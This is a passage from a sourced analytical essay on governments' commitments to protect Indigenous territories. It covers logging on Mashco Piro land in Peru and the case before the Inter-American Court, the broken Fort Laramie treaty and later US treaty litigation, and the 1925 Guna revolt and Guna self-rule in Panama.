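The company could also use the law against the Mashco Piro's defenders. In June 2020, during the pandemic, the health ministry allowed the company to resume logging. FENAMAD warned publicly that the company's workers could infect people who had no immunity. The company sued for damage to its reputation, and in 2021 a judge ordered FENAMAD to publish a letter from the company denying the accusations. The letter also accused FENAMAD of helping illegal loggers obtain land titles. FENAMAD lost its appeals and published the letter in January 2023. The UN rapporteurs feared that such cases would silence Indigenous organisations, which are among the few groups that speak for isolated peoples.

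Meanwhile the Mashco Piro were appearing near settlements more often. One report listed at least fifteen sightings around two communities between December 2019 and July 2020. In August 2022 arrows hit two loggers on the banks of the Tahuamanu, killing one. Two more loggers died in similar attacks in 2024, after entering Mashco Piro territory. Nobody knows whether any Mashco Piro were killed or injured.

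The Forest Stewardship Council then suspended the company's certificate and in 2025 withdrew it permanently. This is one of the few penalties for the logging, and it came from a private body. The company may have lost customers, but the penalty did not close the concessions. *Peruvian government blocks proposal to protect uncontacted Indigenous people’s territory* (Heath, 2026) includes a photograph of a bridge that the company built in August 2025 to take bulldozers deeper into the forest.

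### The Mashco Piro case

FENAMAD asked the Inter-American Commission for emergency protection in 2005, long before these deaths. In March 2007 the Commission told Peru to prevent irreparable harm by outsiders, and that instruction is still in force. FENAMAD also sued in a Peruvian court in 2008 over illegal logging, oil and gas exploration, and road projects. The judge annulled the whole proceeding four years later, by which time FENAMAD had filed a full petition with the Commission.

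The Commission found in 2022 that Peru had violated the rights of the Mashco Piro and of two recently contacted peoples, the Yora and Amahuaca. It criticised the reserve for lacking a buffer and for having boundaries that did not take proper account of how these peoples moved. In December 2023 it gave Peru two months to show that it was complying, then extended the deadline three times. After eleven months without an agreement, it sent the case to the Court.

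In April 2025 Peru enacted a law that allowed the state to punish organisations for using foreign funding for certain purposes, including suing the government. In July the Court ordered Peru not to penalise the victims' representatives, FENAMAD and the legal group EarthRights International, for bringing the case.

The hearing took place in Montevideo on 24 and 25 September 2026. According to ABC News' *Peru faces human rights court over protections for isolated Indigenous peoples* (2026), Peru argued that it had adopted laws, protocols and monitoring systems to protect isolated peoples. Cusurichi replied that the government was not carrying them out. EarthRights International's *Indigenous Leaders in Peru Call for an End of Extractive Activities* (2026) reports that he told the judges FENAMAD and neighbouring Indigenous peoples had kept the checkpoints and monitoring stations running for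 25 years. Maglin Alvarado Vargas, a Yine leader from the village of Monte Salvado, told the Court that it was "in your hands whether they [the isolated peoples] can survive".

Part of the disagreement is about where the Mashco Piro's territory ends. According to the record before the Commission, no logging concession currently overlapped with Indigenous land, yet the 2016 study identified thirteen that did, ten of them still active. Both can be true if the record refers to the present reserve and the study counted concessions on the land it proposed to add. The victims' lawyers want the Court to treat the wider territory as the relevant one. Their other requests include a protective cordon around the territory and official recognition for the Indigenous patrols, according to Actualidad Ambiental's *Corte IDH podría ordenar cese de actividades extractivas para proteger a indígenas* (2026).

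The Court had not ruled by late November 2026. It decided the Ecuadorian case two years after the hearing, and at that pace it would rule on this one in the autumn of 2028.

### The decision not to enlarge the reserve

On 7 October, a few weeks after the hearing, Peru's commission for isolated peoples voted eight to six to reject a study supporting a new reserve, Atacuari, elsewhere in the Amazon (Actualidad Ambiental, *Rechazan estudio que sustenta la creación de reserva para proteger indígenas*, 2026). At the end of the month, it declined to enlarge the Madre de Dios reserve (Sierra Praeli, *Perú*, 2026).

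Accounts of that second decision differ. Survival International called it a refusal that "effectively puts a For Sale sign over the Mashco Piro's territory". ABC News' *Peru's move to reconsider protections for Mashco Piro raises fears* (2026) describes the commission as reopening the 2016 study instead of acting on it. A new study could in theory reach the same conclusion as the old one. For now the difference has little practical effect, because the concessions stay in force either way and the last study has already gone ten years without action.

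The government of Keiko Fujimori, who became president in July 2026, has also asked Congress for powers to legislate by decree. Juliana Bravo, a lawyer for the victims, warned that the government could use these powers to speed up approval of projects inside nature reserves and Indigenous reserves.

### Exceptions and fixed boundaries

Ecuador and Peru show how a protector can take an enclave's resources without openly breaking its promise. One way is to write into the promise an exception for the "national interest" or "public necessity". Governments invoke such exceptions when a resource is valuable, which is when the enclave most needs protection. The government that hopes to gain from the resource also helps decide whether the exception applies.

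An exception worsens the commitment problem by reducing what the protector loses if it takes the land. In the earlier illustration, the promise held for about 17 years. If an exception lets the protector take the land lawfully, with less damage to its reputation, and the loss falls from 10 to 2, the promise holds for only five years.

Exceptions have some merit, because a legislature cannot foresee every emergency and might choose no ban if the only alternative were an absolute one. A narrow exception, such as permission to enter during an epidemic, could save lives. The clauses in Ecuador and Peru are much wider than that, but deleting them would not be enough. Ecuador already had an absolute ban in Article 57, and the government avoided it by redrawing the map of where isolated people lived. A ban without exceptions therefore also needs someone other than the protecting government to establish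 the facts.

Fixed boundaries cause trouble even when everyone respects them. If the Mashco Piro used all the land in the 1999 study equally, they would spend about eight months of every year outside the reserve. Their real use is surely less even. For instance, they collect turtle eggs on the river beaches in the dry season, so a boundary drawn from sightings in another season could miss those beaches.

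A boundary also marks where companies may work. The operator at Armadillo treated the edge of the buffer as the limit of its obligations, and Peru leased out forest outside its new reserve the same year it drew the reserve's boundary. In both places, a boundary meant to protect isolated people made it easier to exploit the rest of their land.

Boundaries that move with isolated people would match where they live more closely than fixed ones, but they are harder to enforce. Police need to know where trespassing begins, and a company will not invest if it can lose its licence because someone finds a footprint. The Inter-American Court chose a fixed zone with a buffer and a review of sightings every two years. This will probably work if governments stop issuing licences in disputed areas between reviews. Otherwise, a review may find isolated people on land that a company already has the right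 to exploit.

Ramón Rivero, who headed the government office for isolated peoples in 2014, thinks the state should finish enlarging the reserve in Madre de Dios and consider compensating the logging companies. In 2002, the state could have kept the land out of the concessions without owing the companies anything.

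## United States treaties with Native American nations

Unlike the Mashco Piro and the Sentinelese, Native American nations negotiated the terms of their protection, often from a position of strength. The United States ratified about 368 treaties with them between 1778 and 1868, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. The US Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land. Ablavsky (2014) traces that provision partly to the years before the Constitution, when the central government could not stop states and squatters from interfering with its treaties.

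The Lakota, the western branch of the people whom the treaties call the Sioux, negotiated one of the strongest written promises any enclave has had. Less than nine years later, they had lost the most valuable land it covered.

### The Fort Laramie treaty and the Black Hills

The Lakota won their treaty by fighting. Led by Red Cloud and others, they attacked the army's forts along a new road through their hunting grounds from 1866 until the government agreed to give the forts up. In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, the government set aside about half of what is now South Dakota as the Great Sioux Reservation, including the Black Hills, a forested mountain range that the Lakota hold sacred. It promised the Sioux "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" and agreed to keep unauthorised outsiders away. In return, the Sioux gave up their claims to land elsewhere and stopped opposing railroads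 outside the reservation, but they kept the right to hunt beyond it while there were enough buffalo.

Under Article 12, no future treaty giving up any part of the reservation would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men living there had signed it. This was meant to stop officials from buying land from a few cooperative chiefs. Some bands, including those of Sitting Bull and Crazy Horse, never signed the 1868 treaty, and WorldHistory.us' *Fort Laramie* notes that they did not consider themselves bound by it.

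In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer reported gold in the Black Hills, and prospectors rushed in. According to the Supreme Court's later opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation*, General Philip Sheridan ordered troops to keep the prospectors out, but he also let it be known that he would support settlement if Congress ended the Lakota's rights. Local newspapers printed his instructions. In 1875 a federal commission offered $6 million for the hills, or $400,000 a year to rent them. The Lakota leaders knew about the gold and would not sell for less than $70 million.

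After the talks failed, President Ulysses Grant secretly decided that the army would no longer resist the miners. The government had promised to keep intruders out, and it broke that promise more than a year before it took the land.

That winter many Lakota were hunting north of the reservation, as the treaty allowed. Officials ordered them to return by 31 January 1876, which the weather made impossible, and the army then treated them as enemies. Lakota and Cheyenne warriors defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June. But the army took the weapons and horses of those who later surrendered, which left them dependent on government rations.

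In August Congress cut off funds for rations until the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. A new commission arrived with a finished agreement and showed it only to chiefs and other leading men. About 10 percent of the adult men signed. Congress enacted the agreement anyway in February 1877. Article 12 had set a clear test for a valid sale, but the Lakota had no court where they could argue that the government had not met it.

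### Allotment and *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*

Congress then broke up the remaining reservations through a policy called allotment. Under the General Allotment Act of 1887, officials divided a reservation into private parcels, typically 160 acres for the head of a family, and sold the "surplus" to settlers. The government held each parcel in trust for 25 years, after which its owner could sell it or lose it for unpaid taxes. Many reformers supported allotment because they thought individual deeds would protect Native families better than tribal treaties. Instead, Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy.

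In 1889 Congress divided the Great Sioux Reservation into several smaller ones and opened about nine million acres to settlers. This time officials did collect signatures from three-quarters of the men, using promises and threats. The following year, US troops killed more than 250 Lakota men, women and children at Wounded Knee, according to Inside Climate News.

The Kiowa, Comanche and Apache in what is now Oklahoma had an 1867 treaty with the same three-quarters rule. In 1900 Congress opened their reservation to settlement under an agreement that too few men had signed, and Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903). It held that Congress had "plenary" (complete) authority over tribal affairs and could pass laws that conflicted with treaties. It also presumed that Congress had acted in good faith, and told the tribes to seek redress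 from Congress.

The ruling had some basis in ordinary law, since the Court had already held that a new statute can override a treaty with a foreign country. But a foreign country can respond by raising tariffs, finding another ally or going to war. By 1903 the Kiowa could do none of these things, so the same rule left them with far less protection.

### The award the Lakota refused

The Sioux could not sue over the Black Hills until Congress gave them permission in 1920. They filed their claim in 1923 and lost in 1942. In 1946 Congress set up a commission to hear tribal claims, and they lost there too, partly because their former lawyers had prepared the case badly. The commission reopened the case and decided in their favour in 1974. A year later, the Court of Claims said that American history would probably never contain a more "ripe and rank" case of dishonourable dealing, but held that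 the 1942 defeat prevented it from awarding interest. Congress removed that obstacle in 1978.

In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the market value of the Black Hills in 1877, plus 5 percent interest a year. The government argued that Congress had only been managing the tribe's property for its benefit, and pointed out that it had eventually spent at least $43 million on rations. The Court judged the case by what Congress had intended in 1877, and found no sign that anyone then had regarded the rations as a fair price for the hills. It also abandoned the presumption of good faith from *Lone Wolf*. Congress can still take treaty land, but it now has to pay compensation if it does so without a genuine effort to give full value.

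Simple interest at 5 percent on the $17.1 million principal came to $855,000 a year, or about $88 million over 103 years, for a total of about $105 million. Compound interest at the same rate would have brought the total to about $2.6 billion.

A payment this late could hardly have deterred Congress in 1877. At 5 percent compound interest, the government would have needed to set aside only about $690,000 that year, or 4 percent of what the hills were worth, to have $105 million in 1980. Congress also had no reason to expect it would ever have to pay, because the Sioux could not sue without its permission.

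The Sioux tribes have refused the money ever since. They hold that the land was never for sale and that accepting payment would amount to selling it (PBS, 2011). The Interior Department invested the award on their behalf and does not publish the balance. Nauman, writing for Buffalo's Fire in April 2025, reported speculation that it exceeded $1 billion, while Weaver, in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, puts it at more than $2 billion.

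The Oglala Sioux Tribe opposed a journalist's request to make the figure public because it feared that publication would help individuals press for immediate payments. This suggests that some people may not support the refusal to take the money. Many Lakota are very poor, and the refusal costs them a great deal, but accepting the money would make it much harder to argue for the land's return.

### When the government bought land and when it took it by force

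The Black Hills are only one case, and an unusual one because of the gold. Three studies cover a much longer record and help test whether the United States broke its promises because doing so became more profitable, as the commitment problem predicts.

In a 1994 economic study, Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney asked why settlers bought land in some periods and took it by force in others. Both sides generally do better by agreeing on a price than by fighting, so Anderson and McChesney looked for changes that would make fighting more attractive. They counted treaties and battles in each decade. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties outnumbered battles from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaty-making stopped.

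Anderson and McChesney attribute the shift from negotiation to war mainly to the growth of a standing army. Settlers who wanted land had previously had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, so they had good reason to negotiate. Once professional soldiers did the fighting at federal expense, settlers could lobby for a war without paying for it. Soldiers could also gain from war, since their "personal welfare increases with warfare", according to a passage quoted by the Independent Institute.

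Early federal policy fits this account. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson thought it would be cheaper to send troops against intruders on Native land than to fight the war they might provoke. By 1875 Grant had a large army and chose to risk war rather than send troops against intruders.

A weakness of the count is that it treats every treaty as a peaceful trade. It would count the 1835 Cherokee removal treaty as evidence of peaceful bargaining, even though only a minority of Cherokee signed it, the Cherokee Nation rejected it as invalid, and the army then marched the Cherokee out of Georgia.

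Spirling (2012), in *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians*, used software to compare the wording of almost 600 treaties and agreements from 1784 to 1911. They differed mainly in how harsh their terms were for giving up land and resources. He explains in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014) that the terms, on average, began to harden in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger relative to the tribes. He found little change in 1871, when Congress ended the president's power to make treaties with tribes, although historians had often treated that year as a turning point.

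Two changes before the 1820s could explain this. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) argues that rivalry between empires had protected Native nations, because each empire needed them as allies. That protection collapsed after 1815, when Britain abandoned its Native allies and Spain gave up Florida, leaving the nations east of the Mississippi with only the United States to deal with. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains instead emphasises the balance of population, which shifted in the settlers' favour after 1812. The two changes happened at almost the same time, so their effects are hard to separate in Spirling's data.

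The number of settlers nearby clearly mattered. In county records from 1790 to 1871, a tribe was more likely to lose its land once even a few settlers had moved into the next county. In Michigan, where settlers wanted the land less than they did in Georgia, the government persuaded only 651 of about 8,000 Native people to move west.

Spirling's method measures what a treaty contains and cannot show whether the government kept it. For example, the Lakota won good terms in 1868, but those terms did not last. They won them decades after treaties had generally become harsher, because they had just fought the army to a standstill in their own territory.

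*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and McConnell, 2021) compared the historical and present lands of 380 tribes, using records from the 1500s onwards. Labroots' *Historical land dispossession makes Native Americans more vulnerable to climate change* (2021) reports that these tribes had lost 98.9 percent of their land. More than 42 percent of them have no federally recognised land today, and the others hold about 2.6 percent of their former area on average. The historical record is incomplete, so the original area was probably larger than the estimate.

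The study also found that tribes had ended up on land that faces greater risks from climate change, including more extreme heat, and is less likely to have oil or gas underneath. The results for farming were mixed. If settlers took the best land first, tribes would be expected to end up with poorer land. The oil and gas finding is weaker evidence of this, since the government drew many reservation boundaries before anyone knew where the oil was.

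Together, the studies support the idea that a promise weakens as the stronger side gains more and loses less from breaking it. They fit the earlier timing illustration less well. The Black Hills promise lasted almost nine years, close to the eight or so in the version with a shrinking penalty, but the match is a coincidence because the illustration's numbers were invented. The real change was also more sudden. The hills became valuable to settlers in a single summer, and the Lakota lost most of their power to resist within about two years, so a protected people may get very little warning.

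### How tribal governments survived

The 1900 census counted only about 237,000 Native Americans, and many officials expected the tribes to disappear. The government sent children to boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages. In the 1950s, under a policy called termination, Congress began ending its recognition of more than a hundred tribes. It abandoned the policy in the 1970s, and many of those tribes have since regained recognition.

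The United States now recognises more than 570 tribes. They run their own governments, and many have courts, police and schools. In the 2020 census, 9.7 million people identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or with another race. The number has grown since 1900, partly because of changes in how people describe themselves. The federal government holds almost 56 million acres in trust for tribes, according to Analysis Group's *Assessing Financial Issues in Tribal Trust Fund Litigation*. This is more land than Native Americans held in 1934, but only about 3 percent of the area of the 48 contiguous states.

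Native American nations have been much more successful at surviving than at keeping their territory. Their members have been US citizens since 1924 and are free to leave their reservations. Tribes have limited self-rule. They choose their own leaders and decide who is a member, but since a 1978 Supreme Court ruling they have generally been unable to prosecute non-Native people for crimes on their land.

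The treaties also remained law. When Congress stopped making new ones in 1871, it agreed to honour those it had already ratified, so a tribe could still rely on a treaty in court long after others had stopped paying attention to it.

### The revival of the Muscogee reservation

The Muscogee (Creek) Nation recovered its reservation in this way. The federal government drove its people out of Alabama and Georgia in the 1830s and promised them a permanent home in what is now eastern Oklahoma. Around 1900, the government divided that land into private parcels. After Oklahoma became a state in 1907, its officials treated the reservation as if it no longer existed, and most of Tulsa grew up inside it.

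In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the Muscogee reservation still existed. An Oklahoma court had convicted Jimcy McGirt, a citizen of the Seminole Nation, of sexually abusing a child. McGirt argued that the abuse had taken place on the reservation, where only the federal government can prosecute a Native American for a crime of this kind. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that Congress can abolish a reservation but must do so clearly, and that it had never done so here. Selling parcels to outsiders had not changed the reservation's boundary.

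Chief Justice John Roberts objected that Congress had done much more than sell land. It had also abolished the Muscogee courts and restricted the Nation's government, and for a century almost everyone had assumed the reservation was gone. He feared the ruling would overturn old convictions and cause confusion about who governed eastern Oklahoma.

Roberts was probably right that Congress, around 1900, expected the tribes to dissolve soon. But Congress never wrote this expectation into law, and ignoring a promise for a long time does not repeal it. Oklahoma's courts soon applied the same reasoning to the Cherokee, Choctaw, Chickasaw and Seminole reservations. With the Muscogee land, these cover about 19 million acres, more than 40 percent of the state.

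Two years later the Court narrowed the effect of *McGirt*, leaving the reservations' boundaries in place but returning some of the power the state had lost within them. Amy Coney Barrett had by then replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had voted with the majority in *McGirt*. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), the Court again ruled five to four, with Gorsuch dissenting, that the state could prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native Americans on reservations. Most lawyers had thought only the federal government could do this. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that a reservation is part of the surrounding state, so the state has authority there unless federal law removes it.

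Judges could revive the promise to the Muscogee because Congress had neglected it but never repealed it. Congress had passed a law transferring the Black Hills, so the judges in that case could only award compensation. The Muscogee also still had a government, with its own courts and police, that could use the powers the ruling recognised.

It helped that the decision took relatively little from other people. Homeowners in Tulsa kept their houses, and the main change was in who could prosecute whom. A ruling that returned the land itself would have met far stronger resistance. It also helped that the judges were not accountable to Oklahoma's voters, although *Castro-Huerta* showed how much could depend on a single appointment.

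### Treaty rights in late 2026

Congress can still override a treaty. The company Simplot wants to store phosphate-processing waste on federal land near Pocatello, Idaho, that it would acquire in an exchange, but the courts have blocked the exchange because the Shoshone-Bannock Tribes have treaty rights there. Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho’s Shoshone-Bannock Tribes push back against BLM, Simplot land swap* (2026) reported in December that the exchange had been added to the military budget bill. If Congress passes the bill with the exchange included, the tribes may lose the treaty rights they defended in court.

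Other tribes are using treaties to challenge federal agencies. In October, the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sued over the government's approval of a new easement for the Dakota Access oil pipeline beneath Lake Oahe, the tribe's source of drinking water. Rickert (2026), in *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe Files New Federal Lawsuit Over Dakota Access Pipeline*, reports that the tribe accuses officials of failing to protect its treaty rights from the risk of a spill.

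The Black Hills are also attracting miners again, this time for lithium, which is used in batteries. Hansel, Samon Ros and Myskow (2026) found in *How the Rush to Mine the Metal of the Future* that companies had staked claims for more than 100 lithium projects across the country and that tribes were among those most affected.

Lakota groups have tried to recover land in the Black Hills. A 1985 Senate bill would have returned about 1.3 million acres of federal land without affecting private property, but it failed. Sioux leaders have since drafted a similar proposal, the He Sapa Restoration Act, according to McGraw Hill's *Oceti Sakowin Fight for Ownership of the Black Hills*. In 2024 a Lakota youth organisation bought about 40 acres beside Bear Butte, a sacred site near the hills (Fortune, 2024).

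The Supreme Court could also reconsider the doctrine behind *Lone Wolf*. Bunk notes that Justice Clarence Thomas has long questioned its historical basis. Ending the doctrine might make treaties harder for Congress to break, but it could also weaken the legal basis for federal laws that tribes rely on, such as those that keep Native children in Native families and protect tribal land from state taxes.

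## The Guna of Panama and an agreement with an outside guarantor

The Guna, who live on Panama's Caribbean coast, had an outside power to turn to, which the Lakota lacked by the time the US Congress broke its treaty with them. Panama in the 1920s was a new and weak state that depended heavily on the United States. When the Guna rose against it in 1925, a US diplomat arrived on a warship, and within two weeks the revolt ended in a peace agreement. Today an assembly of village delegates, the Guna General Congress, governs a territory of about 370 islands and a long strip of mainland. The territory is now called Guna Yala, but older sources call it San Blas and spell the people's name Kuna.

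### The campaign to assimilate the Guna

Colombia, which ruled Panama until 1903, recognised Guna land in an 1870 agreement and mostly left the Guna alone. After independence, Panama's government ignored that agreement. Falla's *Historia kuna, historia rebelde* recounts that a 1908 law set out to bring the country's "savage tribes" to civilised life by peaceful means, through missionaries, schools and colonists.

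Cultural Survival's *Native Rebellion and US Intervention in Central America*, an essay by the anthropologist James Howe, describes how the campaign became coercive. In 1906 the government took 17 boys to the capital to be educated, and in 1915 it opened a police headquarters in San Blas. When the students began returning in 1917, they helped the police change village life. They tried to stop women from wearing nose rings, beaded limb wrappings and the hand-sewn blouses called molas. They banned the festivals that marked a girl's coming of age and set up clubs where young adults had to dance to gramophone records. Police jailed men who kept their wives and daughters away from the clubs.

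Some Guna leaders supported these changes. In June 1922 the governor, Mojica (1922), told Panama's president that leaders in two villages had decided to "abolish completely" the women's traditional dress. In December he reported that the dances were producing "excellent results in our civilizing efforts", although students who danced late into the night were missing their morning classes.

The government knew that its officers were abusing people. In a July 1920 letter reproduced by MIT OpenCourseWare, a senior official ordered an inquiry into one police commander and admitted that the Guna had complained of abuse before. Officials often ordered the police to use persuasion and sometimes punished offenders, but police in the villages frequently ignored these orders.

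The Guna were also losing control of their land and waters. Outsiders came for turtles and forest products, and the government granted American companies concessions for bananas and manganese. Guna leaders hired lawyers and tried to buy land, without success.

### Richard Marsh and the 1925 revolt

Richard Marsh, a former American diplomat, came to Panama in 1923 to look for land where Ford and Firestone could grow rubber. He met three pale-skinned girls and decided he had found a lost white race. The girls were Guna with albinism, which is unusually common among the Guna people. The Guna at first hid others with albinism from him, but in 1924 leaders who wanted a foreign ally introduced him to some.

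Marsh took eight Guna to the United States, three of whom had albinism. Between 1923 and 1925, the *New York Times* ran 27 stories and six editorials on the "white Indians" and his expedition. The publicity did not win him official backing, and President Calvin Coolidge apparently refused to see him.

Marsh returned in January 1925 and wrote a declaration of independence for a "Republic of Tule", named after a word the Guna use for themselves. In the text, reproduced in analectes2rien's *Declaración de Independencia y Derechos Humanos del Pueblo de Tule*, he asks what right Panama had to sell mining land without the Guna's consent. He also writes at length about racial purity, makes hostile claims about Black people, and gives a population of 50,000, though San Blas probably had about 10,000 Guna.

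During carnival in late February, Guna fighters attacked the police posts on the islands. They killed about 30 people, including police, Guna who had worked with them, and children of mixed descent. Falla calls the killing of the children symbolic murder, meant to remove every trace of the men who had abused Guna women.

Historians disagree about how much the revolt depended on Marsh. Falla thinks there would have been only scattered mutinies without him, while Howe argues that the Guna would have rebelled anyway. An introduction to Erice in *La revolución de los indios kunas de Panamá* traces the western attacks to Cartí, where Marsh had his headquarters, but says Guna leaders planned others from Ailigandí, further east. Marsh probably made the rebels more confident of American help, but their grievances were much older than his visit.

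### The USS *Cleveland* and the peace agreement

Panama had no army because the United States had pressed it to disband its forces. Panama asked the Americans to help capture Marsh and sent police with machine guns to San Blas on a boat lent by a banana company. John Glover South, the US minister (head of the American diplomatic mission), followed on the cruiser USS *Cleveland* with American and Panamanian officials.

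The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, expected the ship's presence to deter the Guna "from further resistance". But when South interviewed Guna leaders, he came to believe their complaints. He flew back to the capital to fetch the foreign minister, whom he considered the most open-minded member of the cabinet, and then mediated between the two sides.

*El impacto de la rebelión de los guna en 1925* (Herrera, 2025) reports that some of the talks took place aboard the *Cleveland*. The two sides signed the agreement on 4 March on the island of El Porvenir. The English text published by MIT OpenCourseWare shows that South signed only as a witness, so the United States took on no written duty to enforce the agreement.

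The Guna chiefs accepted Panama's authority and its laws. In return, ministers promised to correct past abuses by the police and respect Guna customs. The police left every village except Narganá, according to *Legado de la Revolución Tule* (Castillo Díaz, 2025). The chiefs denied that Marsh had played any part in the revolt, which let Panama simply expel him. He left on the *Cleveland*.

The agreement stopped the fighting but settled little else. Falla notes that no one signed for Ailigandí or Ustupu, the islands of the revolt's main leaders, Simral Colman and Nele Kantule. The government then tried to weaken the rebel villages by keeping away the trading boats that bought their coconuts. It did not send the police back, but the Guna still had no legal title to their land.

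### How the Guna won legal self-rule

Nele Kantule led the negotiations for a reserve in 1930. His secretary, Rubén Pérez Kantule, had learned about reservations from an American in the Canal Zone who had helped run one in the United States. Panama's main workers' federation gave the Guna delegation legal advice and went with some of its members to meet ministers. Castillo Díaz, drawing on Howe, reports that the Guna agreed to declare their loyalty and vote for the governing party. In December the legislature created a reserve where the Guna held the land in common and outsiders could not buy or rent it.

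A coup overthrew the president a month later, but the reserve survived. Nele Kantule built ties with the new government and kept bargaining with rival parties, which Herrera describes as exchanging votes for land.

In 1938 a new law made San Blas a *comarca*, an Indigenous region within Panama, but it left the boundaries vague and recognised the government's appointed governor rather than Guna leaders. In 1941 the governor forbade Guna congresses without his permission and threatened to punish anyone who disobeyed. Rival Guna leaders did not form a single General Congress until 1945.

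The Guna won much firmer powers in 1953, when Law 16 recognised their authorities and extended the territory to its present limits. According to Land Portal's *Autonomía indígena Panamá*, the law reserved unoccupied land for Indigenous families and allowed only the Congress to grant it to others, under certain conditions. A 1957 law prohibited land sales in the territory. The Congress and village authorities can deal with offences under Guna rules, but Indigenous Planet notes that the 1953 law excludes criminal cases.

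The Congress has since written its own Fundamental Law, *Gunayar Igardummadwala* (2013), which it claims binds government bodies as well as residents and visitors. Castillo Díaz writes that Guna authorities now rarely use the state's 1957 law.

The Guna have strong control over tourism. *El tesoro de San Blas*, Falla's study from the 1970s, describes a government plan for a giant tourist centre at sea, which the state later dropped after Guna resistance. The Congress now reserves tourist businesses for Guna owners. Its legal position on mining is weaker. The 1953 law requires mining companies to pay for damage, which implies that the state can license mines there.

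### Why Panama made a bargain

The Guna had killed police and declared independence, and governments have often destroyed communities for less. American involvement is the clearest reason Panama did not try to do so. As an outside guarantor, the United States could easily put pressure on Panama, because an American official supervised the government's budget and Panama's constitution let US forces intervene to restore order. In October 1925, seven months after the agreement, President Rodolfo Chiari asked for US troops to deal with a rent strike in the capital. Time's *Latin America in Panama* reports that he then invited them to stay and police the city. Chiari's reliance on American soldiers gave him good reason not to defy an American diplomat in San Blas.

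But the United States cared mainly about order near the Canal. Washington seems to have expected South to take Panama's side, and he could easily have done so. His embassy later refused Guna invitations to intervene again, so nobody knows whether the United States would have punished Panama for breaking the agreement. Guna leaders still took their problems to the US military, and Panama could not be sure the Americans would stay out.

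Howe compares the Guna with the Miskito, an Indigenous people in Nicaragua who also had historical ties to English-speaking powers. In the 1980s the United States supported Miskito fighters as part of its campaign against Nicaragua's government, and the Miskito suffered terribly in the war. In Panama the Americans had wanted a quick peace. A powerful outsider can therefore make an enclave less safe if it wants the conflict to continue.

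Panama itself was also weak. Before the revolt, its governor in San Blas had complained of a sinking launch and worried that the Guna might discover how few bullets his police had. Defeating the Guna would have been slow and expensive, particularly if they had retreated into the mainland forest. The gap in power between Panama and the Guna was therefore much narrower than the one between India and the Sentinelese.

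Demand for Guna land was limited, but it still affected the boundary. The 1930 reserve left out land in the west that the government had already promised to an American fruit company. Plant disease and the Depression then ruined the banana business, and the companies had given up their concessions by 1933. Castillo Díaz notes that the Guna are still trying to recover Nurdargana, part of the excluded land. They sued the state in 2009, and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights accepted the claim in 2020. If bananas had stayed profitable, the Guna might have found it much harder to enlarge their territory in 1953.

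Internal unity explains less of the Guna's success than one might expect. Some villages supported the government in 1925, and the main rebel leaders did not sign the peace agreement. The Guna won the reserve and the comarca before they united under one Congress. Unity probably helped them most in winning the stronger law of 1953.

The Guna's skill in dealing with outsiders mattered throughout. They tried legal methods first, then attacked the police posts almost simultaneously, creating a stand-off that both sides had reason to settle. They persuaded South, who had come to restore order, and later made themselves useful to Panamanian politicians, which made the agreement less dependent on American power. Guna self-rule has continued even though the United States gave up its treaty right to intervene in Panama in 1939 and handed over the Canal in 1999.

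American involvement and Panama's weakness probably best explain why the government negotiated in 1925, while votes and the collapse of the banana business do more to explain why it later gave the Guna secure rights. A single case cannot show whether those later gains would have been possible without the first intervention.

### Migration, state services and outside pressure

According to Herrera, slightly more than 63 percent of Panama's 112,319 Guna, or about 71,000 people, now live in the cities of Panama and Colón, outside the territory that their Congress governs. In 1945 a Guna congress required anyone leaving for either city to get permission from the chiefs. Today's migration suggests that members are much freer to leave, but also that many cannot find the work or schooling they want at home.

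The Guna have controlled some of these changes themselves. The old campaign had forced schools on villages, along with police and dances. Nele Kantule later allowed schools in his own community and let other communities decide for themselves. The General Congress accepted schools in 1967, and the last village did so in 2005.

Settlers and developers remain a problem at the edges of the territory. The state administers land around Puerto Obaldía and La Miel in the east, although that land legally belongs to the comarca. In 2021 the government tried to build a road for tourism through Nurdargana without consulting Guna leaders, who rejected it. In September, Wentz (2026) reported in *Comunidade mais isolada do mundo negocia a abertura de terras* that the Guna were debating whether to allow a power line through their territory.

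The Guna also depend on the state for large public works. After the Playón Grande river flooded, the housing ministry promised to move more than 130 Guna families to safer land. By late September 2026 it had delivered a quarter of the materials needed to start building, according to Jiménez (2026), in *Miviot iniciaría reubicación de damnificados en Guna Yala a finales de año*.

### Gardi Sugdub and the rising sea

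The island of Gardi Sugdub is about 300 metres long and 120 metres wide, and almost 1,300 people lived there, according to Latin America Bureau. That left less than 28 square metres of land per resident for housing, paths and everything else. The sea sometimes flooded the streets. Overcrowding and rising water led the community to plan a move in 2010, according to Debates Indígenas' *Overcrowding and climate change in Panama*.

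The government promised a school and hospital by 2014. Mongabay's *Panama delays promised relocation of sinking island community* (2024) found that in 2024 builders were still working on the school and had abandoned the hospital. About 300 families moved to Isber Yala, a new settlement on the mainland, in June 2024. The project cost $15 million, or roughly $50,000 per family, according to The Tico Times' *Panama's Indigenous Families Relocate Amid Rising Sea Levels* (2025).

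Jennifer Davies, one of those who moved, told The World's *Panama has relocated islanders affected by rising sea levels* (2024) that her children were safer after the move, although the cement houses had only two rooms. Other residents stayed on the island. Newsroom Panama's *Remembering Gardi Sugdub the Panama Island Threatened by the Sea* quotes one woman who intended to die where she was born and did not believe the island was sinking. In the same article, Steven Paton, a scientist at the Smithsonian Tropical Research Institute, expected the sea to rise by up to 80 centimetres, but most of the islands stand about 50 centimetres above it.

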